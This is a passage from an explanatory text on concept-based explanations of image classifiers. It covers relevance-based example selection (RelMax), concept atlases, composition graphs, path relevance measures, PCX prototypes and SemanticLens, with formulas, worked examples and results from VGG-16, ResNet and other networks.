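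The receptive field sets an upper limit on the size of a concept. It can cover most of the photograph in high layers, and it covers the whole photograph for a unit in a fully connected layer. The second step therefore uses a CRP heatmap that starts from the channel's own activations. The software smooths the heatmap and blacks out every pixel where the smoothed heatmap is below 40% of its maximum.

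In a photograph of a field of flowers, for example, the crop and heatmap isolate a few red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. The picture shares this colour with the rest of its set, but someone looking at the full photograph would probably have missed it. Preparing the crops and masks took 28 to 50 minutes for the same VGG-16 network.

Masking makes examples easier to read but hides some information, since pixels below the chosen 40% threshold may also have contributed to the activation. A set of examples can also combine images chosen for their relevance with masks based on activation.

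### Examples for one class

One channel may contribute to several classes in different ways, and a set of examples that mixes those classes can make it hard to see what the examples have in common. RelMax can produce a separate set for each class if the user starts propagating relevance from that class's output.

One VGG-16 channel contributes most, on average, to the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The examples from these classes show red berries, red stripes on vehicles and the red flesh on hens' heads, which makes it easy to see that the channel encodes red. The leading classes for another channel are "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail", which share a regular pattern of dots. In a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, a channel for thin lines responds to trouser legs in one class and to bag handles in another.

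ActMax can do something similar if the user first sorts the images by their labels. This assumes that whatever activates the channel in a picture of a hen also supports the class "hen", but the activation may come from another object in the picture or count against the class. RelMax can rank unlabelled images for any class because relevance starts from the network's own score for that class.

This also means RelMax favours images with high class scores. Achtibat and colleagues regard that as an advantage in most cases, since it keeps out images the network can't classify with confidence.

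### Adding a second dataset

Examples can also be ambiguous when the dataset has little variety. Those for a channel in the bird classifier often show whole birds of one species, which share a beak shape, a colour and a plumage pattern, so a viewer can't tell which of these the channel encodes. Achtibat and colleagues added ImageNet photographs to the pool of candidates. The examples then included other objects, and the only feature they shared was a texture of small dots, about three pixels wide, for channel 130 and a red spot for channel 10.

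The bird classifier gives most ImageNet photographs low scores, so they rarely reach the top of an ordinary RelMax ranking. Correcting relevance to make it comparable between images with different class scores brings many more of these photographs into the examples, and they tend to isolate the concept better.

But the correction also removes the filter that kept out unsuitable images. A bird classifier has to assign a photograph of a lorry to some species of bird, and a channel can be highly relevant to that meaningless prediction. Achtibat and colleagues therefore advise caution when using the correction to rank images for a class without using labels. The uncorrected ranking better shows a channel's role in classifying birds.

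### What RelMax can miss

RelMax is only as good as the relevance scores it ranks. Four images for the unit y = ReLU(x1 − x2) show how much depends on the propagation rule:

| Activations (x1, x2) | Output y | Relevance of x1, basic rule | Relevance of x1, z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

ActMax puts (5, 6) first. RelMax puts (4, 3) first under the basic rule and (3, 1) first under the z+ rule, which assigns the whole output to x1 because x2 makes no positive contribution. Both rules exclude the image in which x1 had no effect, but which of the others is most typical depends on the rule. An error in the relevance scores is also hard to notice from the examples, because the same kind of score selects the examples and ranks the channels in the prediction being explained.

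RelMax also leaves out things that a channel detects but the network doesn't use in the available images. Bananas activate channel 350, for example, and someone who wants to know how the network might react to unfamiliar images needs that information. Achtibat and colleagues describe RelMax as a complement to ActMax and consider it sensible to look at both sets of examples, but they warn that the strongest activations can come from untypical images.

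The top of the ranking also leaves out evidence against a class. The ranking starts with the highest positive relevance, so images in which the channel strongly lowered the class score are at the bottom, and readers have to look there to see what the channel counts against.

Both methods show only the top-ranked examples. If a polysemantic channel has one dominant use, all eight examples may illustrate only that use. Class-conditional sets help when the uses belong to different classes, but separating the meanings within a channel requires other methods.

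Even good examples may not suggest a name for a channel's concept. Achtibat and colleagues present a photograph of a koala for which four of the five most relevant channels are located on the animal's face. The examples don't make clear what any of the four responds to, and the fifth seems to encode a tapered shape with no obvious connection to koalas. In their experience, concepts are more distinct in VGG networks than in ResNets, and in more accurate models than in less accurate ones.

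### Evidence from later studies

Several studies since 2024 support the idea that activation alone describes a unit incompletely. Most concern language models, where automated systems write a short description of each feature (a neuron or direction inside the model) from the text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested such descriptions by steering, or artificially strengthening a feature and observing the model's output. Descriptions based on activating text failed to capture how the features affected the output. Descriptions based on the words a feature made more likely did better, and combining both kinds scored best overall. This result supports using activation and relevance together rather than replacing one with the other.

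In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise activation-based examples for what they call locality bias, the assumption that the text right around an activation is enough to explain it. They used a variant of LRP to trace neuron activations in the language model Llama 3.1 8B back to earlier words. The preceding eight tokens (words or parts of words) accounted well for the activations only in the first three layers.

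Arora and colleagues replace the activating examples with profiles that record which input tokens drove a neuron and which outputs it affected. In a test on questions about state capitals, a language model read a description of a group of neurons and predicted the group's profile. For effects on the output, the predictions had an average correlation with the true values of 0.81 for automatic descriptions and 0.65 for human-written ones. For the inputs, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.78. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because Arora and colleagues generated several candidates and kept the one with the best score.

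In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) look beyond the examples that activate a feature most strongly. They divide the feature's activations into 20 bands and draw 100 examples from the whole range, with extra weight on the rare strong activations. They then group the examples by the internal components that caused the feature to activate, so that they can describe different meanings separately. They designed this method for features trained to be active only rarely. For ordinary neurons, whose weak activations are noisier, they consider the usual focus on the strongest examples more sensible.

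For image models, *VITAL* (2025) uses relevance to synthesize images. It adjusts an image until its internal features resemble those of real reference images, and it multiplies each feature's activation by its LRP relevance so that irrelevant background counts less. It computes this relevance starting from the neuron under study, so the result shows what drives the neuron, not how a class output uses it. For intermediate neurons, it still selects the reference images by ranking them by activation.

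The number of examples matters too. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measured the quality of automatic labels generated from ActMax examples for neurons in the final feature layers of four image classifiers. For ResNet, the labels improved steeply up to about 15 examples and then levelled off. For the two VGG networks, they were best with 5 examples and gradually got worse as more were added. A fixed set of eight may therefore suit some networks better than others.

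None of this work compares ActMax and RelMax images on the same channels, and the usual test with human participants would not show which images better convey what a channel is used for. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) used a typical version of this test on 50 units of GoogLeNet. Participants looked at images that illustrated a unit, then judged which of two similar photographs would activate it more. This favors ActMax, which selects examples by activation. In a fair test of RelMax, participants would also have to judge in which of two photographs the channel contributed more to the prediction, and researchers would have to check the answers by deleting the channel.

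## Concept atlases and composition graphs for one prediction

To understand one prediction, a reader has to compare many conditional heatmaps, each with its own set of example images. Achtibat and colleagues combine them in two kinds of picture. A concept atlas colours each part of the image by the channel that matters most there, and a composition graph shows which lower-layer channels contribute to a high-level channel.

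### Building a concept atlas

The software divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It then computes a conditional heatmap for each channel in the chosen layer and ranks the channels in each superpixel by their region scores. It fills each superpixel with the top channel's colour and adds dots in the second channel's colour.

In the small network with hidden units A and B, we can treat each input as a superpixel. A scores 2, 4 and 0 on the three inputs, and B scores 0, −1 and −1, so the first two inputs get A's colour. A also ranks first on the third input, because 0 is more than −1, even though A doesn't depend on that input.

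A threshold prevents this kind of misleading colour. The software divides each superpixel's relevance by its number of pixels to get a relevance density, and leaves blank any superpixel whose density is below a tenth of the highest. The densities here are 2, 3 and −1, so the cut-off is 0.3 and the third input stays blank.

A blank area may therefore have had no effect on the prediction, or it may have contained evidence against the class, as in the third input. For a network that classifies faces as male or female, Achtibat and colleagues instead chose which channels to display by absolute relevance. The leading concepts for one face classified as female then included beards, which counted against that class.

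An atlas can also use single pixels instead of superpixels. The density at a pixel is then a weighted average over its surroundings. Without this averaging, the threshold could easily hide a concept that is important overall but spread thinly over a large area. Single-pixel atlases show smaller details than superpixel atlases, but they become noisy when the network uses many concepts or the heatmaps are grainy.

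### Reading an atlas

The atlas for the Northern Flicker uses five channels from an intermediate layer of the bird classifier. Achtibat and colleagues named the channels based on each one's example images. Two respond to dots, and the others respond to red spots, black eyes and stripe-like patterns. The red-spot and black-eye channels dominate the head, and the two dot channels fill most of the upper body. The red-spot channel also ranks second in part of the tail, where the bird has a red stripe that the network also used as evidence.

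The concept atlas of Achtibat and colleagues covers a single image and a single layer. They took the idea from the Activation Atlas, which arranges the activations from millions of images on one map. Mapping which concepts drive which classes across a dataset takes further steps.

An atlas can reveal that a network predicted an object's label without using the object itself. VGG-16 gave the label "swimming trunks" to a photograph of a man standing in water. Of the five most relevant channels, three responded to his upper body, skin and hair, and two to the water. None responded to the trunks, which suggests that the network relied on a shortcut.

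The five leading channels don't always cover all the evidence. In a picture of a hedge maze, four responded to stripes or parallel lines and marked the paths, and the fifth responded to grass texture. The ordinary heatmap also highlighted the trees at the top and both lower corners, which these five channels left largely unexplained. Achtibat and colleagues suggest grouping similar channels, so that four versions of "parallel lines" don't take up most of the list, or ranking the channels separately for the unexplained areas.

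The colours also don't show how far the top channel's score is above the others. An atlas would fill the patch of flowers below the cat and dog with the flowerpot channel's colour, although almost 94% of the evidence there came through other channels. Readers therefore also need the scores to judge how important a concept is.

### Ranking concepts within one region

A user can also pick one region and list its most relevant channels. In a photograph of a white stork, the top three channels for the beak responded to red or red-orange, while those for the right wing responded to parallel lines, fine lines and a woolly texture. For a tabby cat, the top channels responded to dark and grey shades on the head, and to stripes and white lines on the whiskers. The ResNet used by Achtibat and colleagues thus relied on different kinds of features in different parts of the same animal.

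*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* arranges these scores in a table with a row for each channel and a column for each region. Each row shows where a channel's evidence lies, as a conditional heatmap does, and each column shows which channels carry a region's evidence, as an atlas does. The table also includes the relevance that goes to bias terms, so the totals match exactly across both rows and columns.

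*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) applies this table to the heads and bodies of animals in 200 photographs. Half of the head's evidence passed through only 24 of the 512 channels in a high layer, compared with 65 channels in a lower one. The ten leading channels for the head drew 76% of their evidence from it. In all 200 photographs, the head's share of their evidence exceeded its share of the ordinary heatmap, so these channels did favour the head. But about a quarter of their evidence came from elsewhere, so the top channel in a region may not be specific to it.

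### Cost and hard-to-read cases

Most of the computing time goes into preparing the example images. For VGG-16 and 50,000 photographs, this took 49 to 77 minutes, depending on the graphics card. Users can shorten it by splitting the photographs among several cards.

Explaining one prediction then takes only seconds, even with heatmaps for all 512 channels of a layer. Achtibat and colleagues note that an atlas needs only a fraction of these channels. But leaving out channels with low total scores is somewhat risky, because a channel can have the highest score in a small region without ranking high overall, as the vegetation channels did in the picture of the cat and dog.

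An atlas is hard to read when the concepts its colours stand for are unclear. Achtibat and colleagues show several explanations that they found hard to interpret. For a lamp shade, three of the five leading channels might respond to the brushy texture of the shade, to its bottom edge, or to both. The example images and heatmaps aren't enough to tell which. For the koala, three of the channels on the face might respond to fur as well as to the eye.

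A third case, a Gray Catbird, shows how the choice of example images can make a channel hard to interpret. Two of its leading channels clearly respond to grey. Another seems to respond to grey birds but also to straight lines, since many birds in its examples have long, straight beaks. All the examples came from a dataset of birds, and Achtibat and colleagues think more varied pictures would help. For the lamp shade, they suggest looking at the lower-level channels that feed the unclear ones.

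### Tracing a concept into lower layers

Adding up the LRP messages between two channels gives the share of the upper channel's relevance that passes to the lower one. If channel j has units at positions (p,q) and channel i, in the layer below, has units at positions (u,v), this sum is

R_(i←j)(x | θ) = Σ_(u,v) Σ_(p,q) R_((u,v,i)←(p,q,j))(x | θ)

To build a composition graph, the user picks a channel, ranks the channels below it by this sum and keeps the top two or three. Repeating this for each of them adds another level. Thicker lines between channels represent larger shares of relevance. These diagrams are called attribution graphs on PyPI, a name researchers also use for diagrams of circuits in language models.

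Some earlier diagrams of this kind used the network's weights and so described a class or the whole model. The shares in a composition graph also depend on the activations, so they can differ between two photographs of the same class.

The main example starts from channel 102 in a high layer of VGG-16, which Achtibat and colleagues call "animal on branch". The photograph shows a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. The graph goes down two levels and keeps the two strongest channels at each step. Some of the lower channels respond to the branch and have labels such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and others respond to the plumage and have labels such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". Channel 102 therefore combined evidence for an animal with evidence for something horizontal beneath it. This supports the name they chose from the example images.

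A graph can also show that a channel's name covers two different things. The channel "animal in dry grassland" contributed to the classification of a leopard, and its heatmap marked both the animal and the background. The strongest lower-layer channels responded to vegetation and a weaker one to spots, so in this photograph the concept depended more on the grass than on the leopard.

### Why each branch needs its own pass

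One backward pass through "animal on branch" gives the relevance of every channel in every lower layer. This is enough for the first level of the graph but not for the second, because the relevance of a channel two layers down is a sum of messages from all the channels in between. In the small network, a single pass likewise merges the routes through A and B.

The software therefore runs a new pass for each channel it expands, masking all the other channels in that layer. A graph with two levels and two branches at each step takes three passes, one for the starting channel and one for each channel below it. A third level would take four more. The number of passes and the number of example sets a person has to interpret both grow quickly with depth. Achtibat and colleagues expect that analysing such graphs by hand will soon become impractical and that users will need automatic summaries.

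These graphs are also better at showing what supported a concept than what worked against it. Under the z+ propagation rule, a lower channel that suppressed "animal on branch" would receive no relevance through the suppressing connections.

Keeping only the strongest channels at each step can also miss the strongest connection. Suppose channel P has a relevance of 50 and passes 10 to each of five lower channels, while channel Q has a relevance of 40 and passes 30 to a single lower channel. A search that starts with the most relevant channel follows P and finds a connection with a relevance of 10, missing the connection from Q with a relevance of 30. Xiong and colleagues criticize applying CRP layer by layer for this reason and propose scoring combinations of channels directly.

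### A relevance measure for whole paths

The theory of Xiong and colleagues, the normalized relevance measure, gives every set of walks through the network a relevance that obeys three conditions:

- The empty set has relevance 0.
- The set of all walks has relevance 1.
- If two sets have no walks in common, the relevance of their union is the sum of their relevances.

Probabilities obey the same conditions but can't be negative, whereas the relevance of a walk can be. The relevance of a single walk is a product of LRP shares:

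R(n_0, …, n_L) = R(n_0 | n_1) · R(n_1 | n_2) · … · R(n_(L−1) | n_L) · R(n_L)

Here n_0 is the input neuron on the walk and n_L is the output neuron. Each factor R(n_(l−1) | n_l) is the fraction of n_l's relevance that LRP passes to n_(l−1), scaled so that the fractions from each neuron add up to 1.

In the small network, the output passes 6/4 = 1.5 of its relevance to A and −0.5 to B. A passes two thirds of its share to the second input, so the walk from the output through A to the second input has a relevance of 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. The other three walks have relevances of 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25, and the four relevances add up to 1. Multiplying each by the output score of 4 gives the earlier values of 4, 2, −1 and −1.

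The joint relevance of several neurons in different layers is the sum over all walks that pass through every one of them. In these terms, the methods described so far differ only in which neurons the walks must include:

| Method | Walks must include | Example in the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heatmap | Input and output | Second input: 0.75 |
| Channel ranking and RelMax | Channel and output | A: 1.5 |
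| Concept-conditional heatmap | Input, channel and output | Second input and A: 1 |

A connection in a composition graph is also a joint relevance, in this case of two channels and the output.

Dividing one relevance by another gives a conditional relevance, just as with probabilities. The share of the second input's relevance that passes through A is 1/0.75, or about 133%, and the share through B is about −33%. An atlas ranks channels by the same comparison when it colours a region.

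The analogy with probability can fail when some shares are negative. Adding a requirement never makes an event more probable, and Xiong and colleagues likewise describe joint relevance as shrinking when neurons from additional layers are added. But with negative shares it can grow. For example, the second input alone has a relevance of 0.75, while the second input and A together have a relevance of 1. This can't happen when all the shares are non-negative, as they are under the z+ rule.

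### Comparing scores across layers

The relevances of all walks sum to 1, so the relevances of the neurons in each layer do too, and scores from different layers are on the same scale. Xiong and colleagues handle skip connections by adding imaginary copies of the skipped neuron to the layers in between. These copies only pass the value on, so the prediction doesn't change. In the version of the small network that also adds its first input directly to the output, the hidden layer would gain a third unit with a relevance of 1. The relevances of the three hidden units would then sum to the full score of 5, and a mask could block the direct route like any other route.

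Scores from different layers are on the same scale, but they can't simply be added, because the same walk may pass through neurons in both layers and would be counted twice. Xiong and colleagues therefore define an additive version, which divides each walk's relevance equally among the neurons it visits. In a preliminary comparison on VGG-16, the heatmaps from this version changed little from one set of selected neurons to another, so it was less useful for telling routes apart.

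An experiment with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, demonstrates the effect of normalization. Each sequence had 100 steps. Only step 80 varied, and it determined the correct label. The trained network classified every sequence correctly, so an explanation should single out step 80. The normalized scores did so, while the unnormalized scores became enormous for the earliest steps.

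This test used a propagation rule that multiplies the total relevance by 1.5 at every step backwards, so 20 steps multiply it by more than 3,000. CRP's usual rules don't inflate relevance this way, so in a plain stack of layers, normalization makes a much smaller difference than this example suggests.

### Testing pairs of channels in VGG-16

Xiong and colleagues then tested whether joint relevance predicts what happens when they delete neurons. Deleting two channels together doesn't isolate the routes that use both, because each channel also has effects of its own. They therefore calculate a joint contribution from four outputs:

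C = f − f_1 − f_2 + f_12

Here f is the normal output, f_1 and f_2 are the outputs after deleting only the first or only the second channel, and f_12 is the output after deleting both. For A and the second input of the small network, this gives 4 − (−2) − 1 + (−1) = 4, which equals their joint relevance before normalization.

They compared joint relevance with three simpler scores: the sum of the neurons' separate LRP scores, the drop in the output after deleting all the selected neurons, and the sum of their activations. The tests used a small network for handwritten digits and 100 ImageNet photographs classified by VGG-16. The table gives each score's average correlation with the joint contribution, where 1 would be a perfect match:

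| Score | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG-16 channels | VGG-16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of LRP scores | 0.457 | 0.010 | below 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Deletion | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | below 0.001 | 0.162 |

For channels in VGG-16, joint relevance was the only score with more than a negligible correlation (0.528). The three alternatives were weak baselines, though, since none is designed to separate an interaction from the individual effects. The correlation is also moderate, so the ranking is a useful guide to which pairs matter but doesn't replace deleting them.

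A CRP pass with one condition in each of the two layers follows the same walks as the new method, and Xiong and colleagues used the same propagation rules for VGG-16 as the original CRP work. Both methods should therefore give a pair of channels the same score, apart from scaling. The new method's advantage is that it searches all pairs instead of first selecting the top channel in the upper layer.

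The strongest pairs were often easy to relate to the object. The top pair's heatmap focused on the head or eye for a bird, the fins for a picture of whales, and the body for a tench (a freshwater fish). The ordinary heatmaps didn't separate these features from the rest of the evidence.

Many channels in VGG-16 are highly correlated, so Xiong and colleagues also tested larger units. They grouped the positions in a layer into eight clusters by how similar their activations were, then paired clusters from an early layer with clusters from a late one. In a photograph of two goldfish, the strongest pair marked the upper fish's body, the third strongest marked the lower fish's body, and the fifth marked the upper fish's tail and fins. The second and fourth marked the background.

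Joint relevance had a smaller lead here, with a correlation of 0.399 against 0.344 for deletion. The clusters group image positions rather than channels, so they work more like superpixels drawn from the network's activations. They separate the fish from the background, but a reader still needs the channels and their example images to learn which features of the fish the network used.

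## Which concepts drive which classes across a dataset

A concept atlas explains a network's prediction for one photograph. To learn how the network recognises a whole class, researchers have to combine the relevance scores of many predictions. Averaging is the simplest way, but it can hide cases where the network uses different evidence in different pictures of the same class.

### Ranking the classes that use a channel

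To measure how much class k depends on channel c, the software starts relevance at the output for k in each of the N_k images of that class and averages the channel's scores:

R̄_c(k) = (1/N_k) Σ_x R_c(x | {output: k})

The relevance scores from the LRP passes that RelMax already needs can be arranged in a table with a row for each channel and a column for each class. A row shows which classes a channel is relevant to, and a column shows which channels a class depends on.

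Achtibat and colleagues use the rows to interpret channels. The red detector that helps predict strawberries, ambulances and hens is channel 457 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Channel 126, one layer below, may respond to anything worn around the neck. It looks like a tie detector, but its leading classes include "neck brace" and "academic robe" as well as "bow tie" and "suit".

Classes with high output scores tend to rank higher in these rankings for every channel unless the user adjusts each image's relevance for the size of its class score.

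Even after the correction, averaging relevance loses information. A channel with a relevance of 10 in one image out of ten and 0 in the others has the same average as a channel with a relevance of 1 in every image. If a channel's relevance is +5 in half the images and −5 in the rest, its average is 0, although it affected every prediction. A high average also doesn't show whether the network is using a valid feature or a shortcut. For example, VGG-16's channel for thin white lines responds to whiskers for "puma" and to a watermark for "safe".

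### Channels that respond alike but count differently

Several channels in a layer often respond to nearly the same thing, so grouping them would leave fewer to inspect. Achtibat and colleagues compare two channels, q and p, by their activations on the k reference images of q:

cos_qp = (1/k) Σ_m (z_m^q · z_m^p) / (‖z_m^q‖ ‖z_m^p‖)

Here z_m^q lists the activations of channel q at every position in image m. Each term is 1 if the two channels are active at the same positions in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active at the same position. Channel p has reference images of its own, on which the result may differ, so the final similarity is the average of both directions:

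ρ_qp = ½ (cos_qp + cos_pq)

It lies between 0 and 1, because activations can't be negative after a ReLU. Achtibat and colleagues then map the layer with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat surface.

The measure is of little use in fully connected layers because each channel has only one activation per image, so the cosine of any two active channels is 1. In the small network, hidden units A and B would count as identical, even though their relevances are 6 and −2.

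In an upper layer of a VGG-16 network, one cluster of channels surrounds channel 446. The reference images for these channels show typewriter and laptop keys, remote control buttons, round dials, and roofing shingles photographed at an angle. Achtibat and colleagues describe the common theme as "button" or "small tile". Someone simplifying the network might merge these channels into a single concept.

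The cluster contains the button and keyboard channels from the remote control and laptop photographs. In those photographs, the channels for round buttons and the one for keyboard layouts had relevance of opposite sign, so merging them would erase a distinction that the network uses to tell the two objects apart.

This is one cluster, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such opposites are. The table of average relevances could help find more of them. Suppose one channel has averages of 3 for "remote control" and −1 for "laptop", and another has −1 and 3. The cosine between these two lists is −0.6, no matter how similar the channels' activations are.

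### Finding a class's typical strategies

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) look for groups of predictions within a class that use the same evidence, instead of averaging the whole class. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), records a concept relevance vector ν for every training image of the class, which lists the relevance of each channel in one layer. It divides each vector by the sum of its absolute values, so the entries become shares of the total absolute relevance. Each image is then a point in a space with one axis per channel, and images that the network recognised in similar ways lie close together.

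PCX describes this cloud of points with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

p^k(ν) = Σ_i λ_i^k N(ν; μ_i^k, Σ_i^k)

For class k, component i has a weight λ_i^k, a centre μ_i^k and a covariance matrix Σ_i^k. The weights add up to 1. The covariance matrix describes how much each channel's relevance varies and which channels vary together. Each component is a prototype, a typical strategy for recognising the class, and the user chooses the number of prototypes. A centre is an average that usually matches no real image, so PCX illustrates it with the closest training image.

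The mixture gives a standard against which to judge a new prediction. Its log-likelihood, log p^k(ν), is low if the network's evidence was unusual for the class. The component with the highest density at ν is the closest strategy. Subtracting that component's centre shows where the two differ:

Δ = ν − μ

Large positive entries in Δ belong to concepts that the network used more than usual, and large negative entries to concepts it used less.

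In one example, a network classifies a photograph as a flamingo with a slightly lower likelihood than normal. The closest prototype represents flamingos standing in water. The water concept is more relevant in the photograph than in that prototype, and the red concept is less relevant, because there is a lot of water and the bird is rather pale. An ordinary CRP explanation would list both concepts without showing that their proportions were unusual.

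The likelihood also depends on which deviations normally occur together. As a made-up case, suppose that red usually has a share of 0.5 and water a share of 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new picture has shares of 0.3 and 0.4, so Δ is (−0.2, +0.2). The Gaussian measures the deviation as

δ = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

If the two shares vary independently, δ is 8. If water's share usually rises when red's falls, with a correlation of −0.8, δ falls to about 4.4 and the picture is less surprising. If the shares usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of +0.8, δ is 40. The differences in Δ are the same in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from Δ alone which combination of concepts made a prediction unusual.

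An unusual prediction can still be correct. Dreyer and colleagues show several outliers that the networks classified correctly, including two where part of the evidence had nothing to do with the object. One is an ostrich behind a fence, where the fence was highly relevant and concepts for the shape of the head were missing. The other is an ambulance in a very low-resolution picture, where a concept for blur provided much of the evidence.

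### What the prototypes revealed in ImageNet

PCX can compare classes by using a single prototype for each. Dreyer and colleagues compared the first 20 ImageNet classes this way and found that the fish formed one cluster and the birds another. The prototypes for the brambling and the robin, two small birds, have a cosine similarity of 80%, which measures how closely their patterns of relevance align, not the fraction of evidence they share. Orange-brown colouring is relevant for both. A spotted grey and white texture points to the brambling, and a combination of brown, white and black patches to the robin.

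With several prototypes, differences within a class appear. Eight prototypes for "hen" separated brown, white and black birds, and those for polar bears separated animals on ice, in water and against a grey background. Other prototypes exposed faults in the training data:

- **Wrong labels:** The class "tiger cat" contained tigers, "passenger car" (a railway carriage) contained buses, and "lacewing" (an insect) contained Leopard Lacewing butterflies.
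- **Misleading company:** The network used cats as evidence for "carton" and "bucket", dogs for "tennis ball", and fences for "white wolf".
- **Poor pictures:** Blur was relevant for "milk can", "Windsor tie" and a species of duck, because many of their training images had a low resolution.

A fault can also come from how engineers prepare the images. The class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, had a prototype made up of images of men in uniform whose heads were outside the frame. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to random cropping, a common way of adding variety to training data. In these images, the uniforms were highly relevant and the channel for the helmet's domed shape had almost no relevance.

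The number of prototypes affects which strategies appear typical of a class. For the class "carton", pictures of cats in cardboard boxes form a group of outliers when there is one prototype, but get their own prototype when there are eight, so the network's reliance on cats becomes one of the typical strategies. The network also gave these pictures a high probability of being cartons, so checking its confidence would not have revealed this reliance.

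A high likelihood therefore means that a strategy was common in the training data, but the strategy may still be flawed. For example, the most characteristic concept of the single "carton" prototype is a watermark, so a new picture with the same watermark could pass as ordinary. Dreyer and colleagues recommend that a person first examine the prototypes and approve or reject the strategy each one represents. PCX can then check new predictions automatically by assigning them to these strategies.

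### How well PCX sorts predictions

Nobody knows a network's true strategies, so Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX by treating classes as known strategies. They pooled eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as eight kinds of cat, and fitted eight prototypes. They then measured coverage, the share of new predictions that PCX assigned to the correct prototype. Random guessing would give 12.5%.

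In a second test, PCX had to recognise predictions from five further classes of the same family as outliers. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier looks more unusual than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares PCX with k-means, a simpler clustering method that uses only distances to the centres:

| Network | Coverage, PCX | Coverage, k-means | Outliers, PCX | Outliers, k-means |
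|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 56.4% | 55.7% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.5% | 62.8% | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 71.3% | 66.9% | 82.8% | 77.6% |

These results are far better than guessing, but PCX still assigned between 29% and 44% of predictions to the wrong strategy. The classes were closely related, which made the task hard. The figures are averages over layers, and higher layers did better than lower ones. All the figures come from applying the ε rule throughout the network, which gave the best coverage among the attribution methods that Dreyer and colleagues compared.

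Users must choose the number of prototypes. More prototypes improve coverage and outlier detection, and each one concentrates its relevance on fewer concepts, which makes it easier to interpret. But the prototypes also become less stable, changing more when they are fitted to a different part of the data. Dreyer and colleagues leave choosing the number automatically to future work.

Another test used images that didn't belong to any class the network knew, such as photographs of textures and rooms shown to a bird classifier. Researchers call these out-of-distribution images. Dreyer and colleagues compared PCX with three established detectors. MSP looks at the highest class probability, Energy combines all the output scores, and Mahalanobis fits Gaussians to activations. The table gives the average AUC across three networks and four collections of unfamiliar images:

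| Training data | PCX | PCX, distance only | Energy | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 98.0% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 87.2% | 80.9% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 84.3% |

PCX did best on the bird classifiers, and Energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. Much of the gap on birds comes from EfficientNet, one of the three networks, where Energy failed badly. On the other two networks, Energy averaged about 95% and 96%, compared with 98% and 99% for PCX.

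Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the method's covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images. The bird dataset has about 30 training images per species, while a covariance matrix for 512 channels contains more than 131,000 distinct numbers. But the version that ignores covariance and uses only the distance to the centre still reached 97.1%, so most of the success on birds didn't depend on those estimates.

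Users can investigate PCX's mistakes, which gives it a practical advantage over the other detectors. For example, it accepted one blurred, unfamiliar picture as a normal "Windsor tie". Blur was the leading concept in both the picture and the closest prototype, so the missed detection could be traced to a flaw in the classifier.

### Searching a network by meaning

PCX finds the channels that matter for a class, but someone still has to look at example images to learn what those channels encode. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* presents a method that automates this step. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI. SemanticLens uses a second model, such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions to represent pictures and text as vectors in the same space, so a photograph of a dog and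 the word "dog" get similar vectors.

SemanticLens first collects the 30 images that activate a channel most and uses CRP to crop each one, leaving out parts whose relevance is below 1% of the maximum. The second model, F, converts each crop into a vector. The average of these vectors represents the channel:

ϑ_k = (1/m) Σ_x F(x)

Here m is the number of crops x for channel k. To search for a concept, the user enters a word or a picture, which F also converts into a vector. SemanticLens then ranks the channels by

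s(ϑ_probe, ϑ_k) − s(ϑ_empty, ϑ_k)

where s is cosine similarity and ϑ_empty is the vector for an empty text, which serves as a baseline. The same score can attach labels: each channel gets the best match from a list of words, or no label if none of them beats the baseline.

The vectors in SemanticLens describe what activates each channel, because relevance doesn't affect which images it collects. A search for "reptile" might well miss VGG-16's channel 350, which helps the network recognise alligators but responds most strongly to vehicles and vegetables. To capture how the network uses each channel, a separate step applies CRP to score the channel's relevance to each prediction. CRP also provides the links in graphs that show how groups of channels with the same label feed into one another.

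In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" returned one neuron for people wearing a hijab and another for people with dark skin. The relevance scores showed that the network used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, a possible fairness problem that the search alone would not have revealed. More than a hundred neurons matched "dog", but none matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, which suggests a gap in what the network had learned about oxen.

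SemanticLens can also compare two networks, M and N, without any labels. For each channel in M, it finds the most similar channel in N, and it averages these best similarities:

S_(M→N) = (1/|V_M|) Σ_(ϑ ∈ V_M) max_(ϑ' ∈ V_N) s(ϑ, ϑ')

V_M and V_N are the sets of channel vectors. The result depends on the direction of comparison, since a large network may contain everything a small one has learned, but not the reverse. For example, of two versions of ResNet-50, the one with less training used a single concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat, while the one with more training had a separate concept for the dog.

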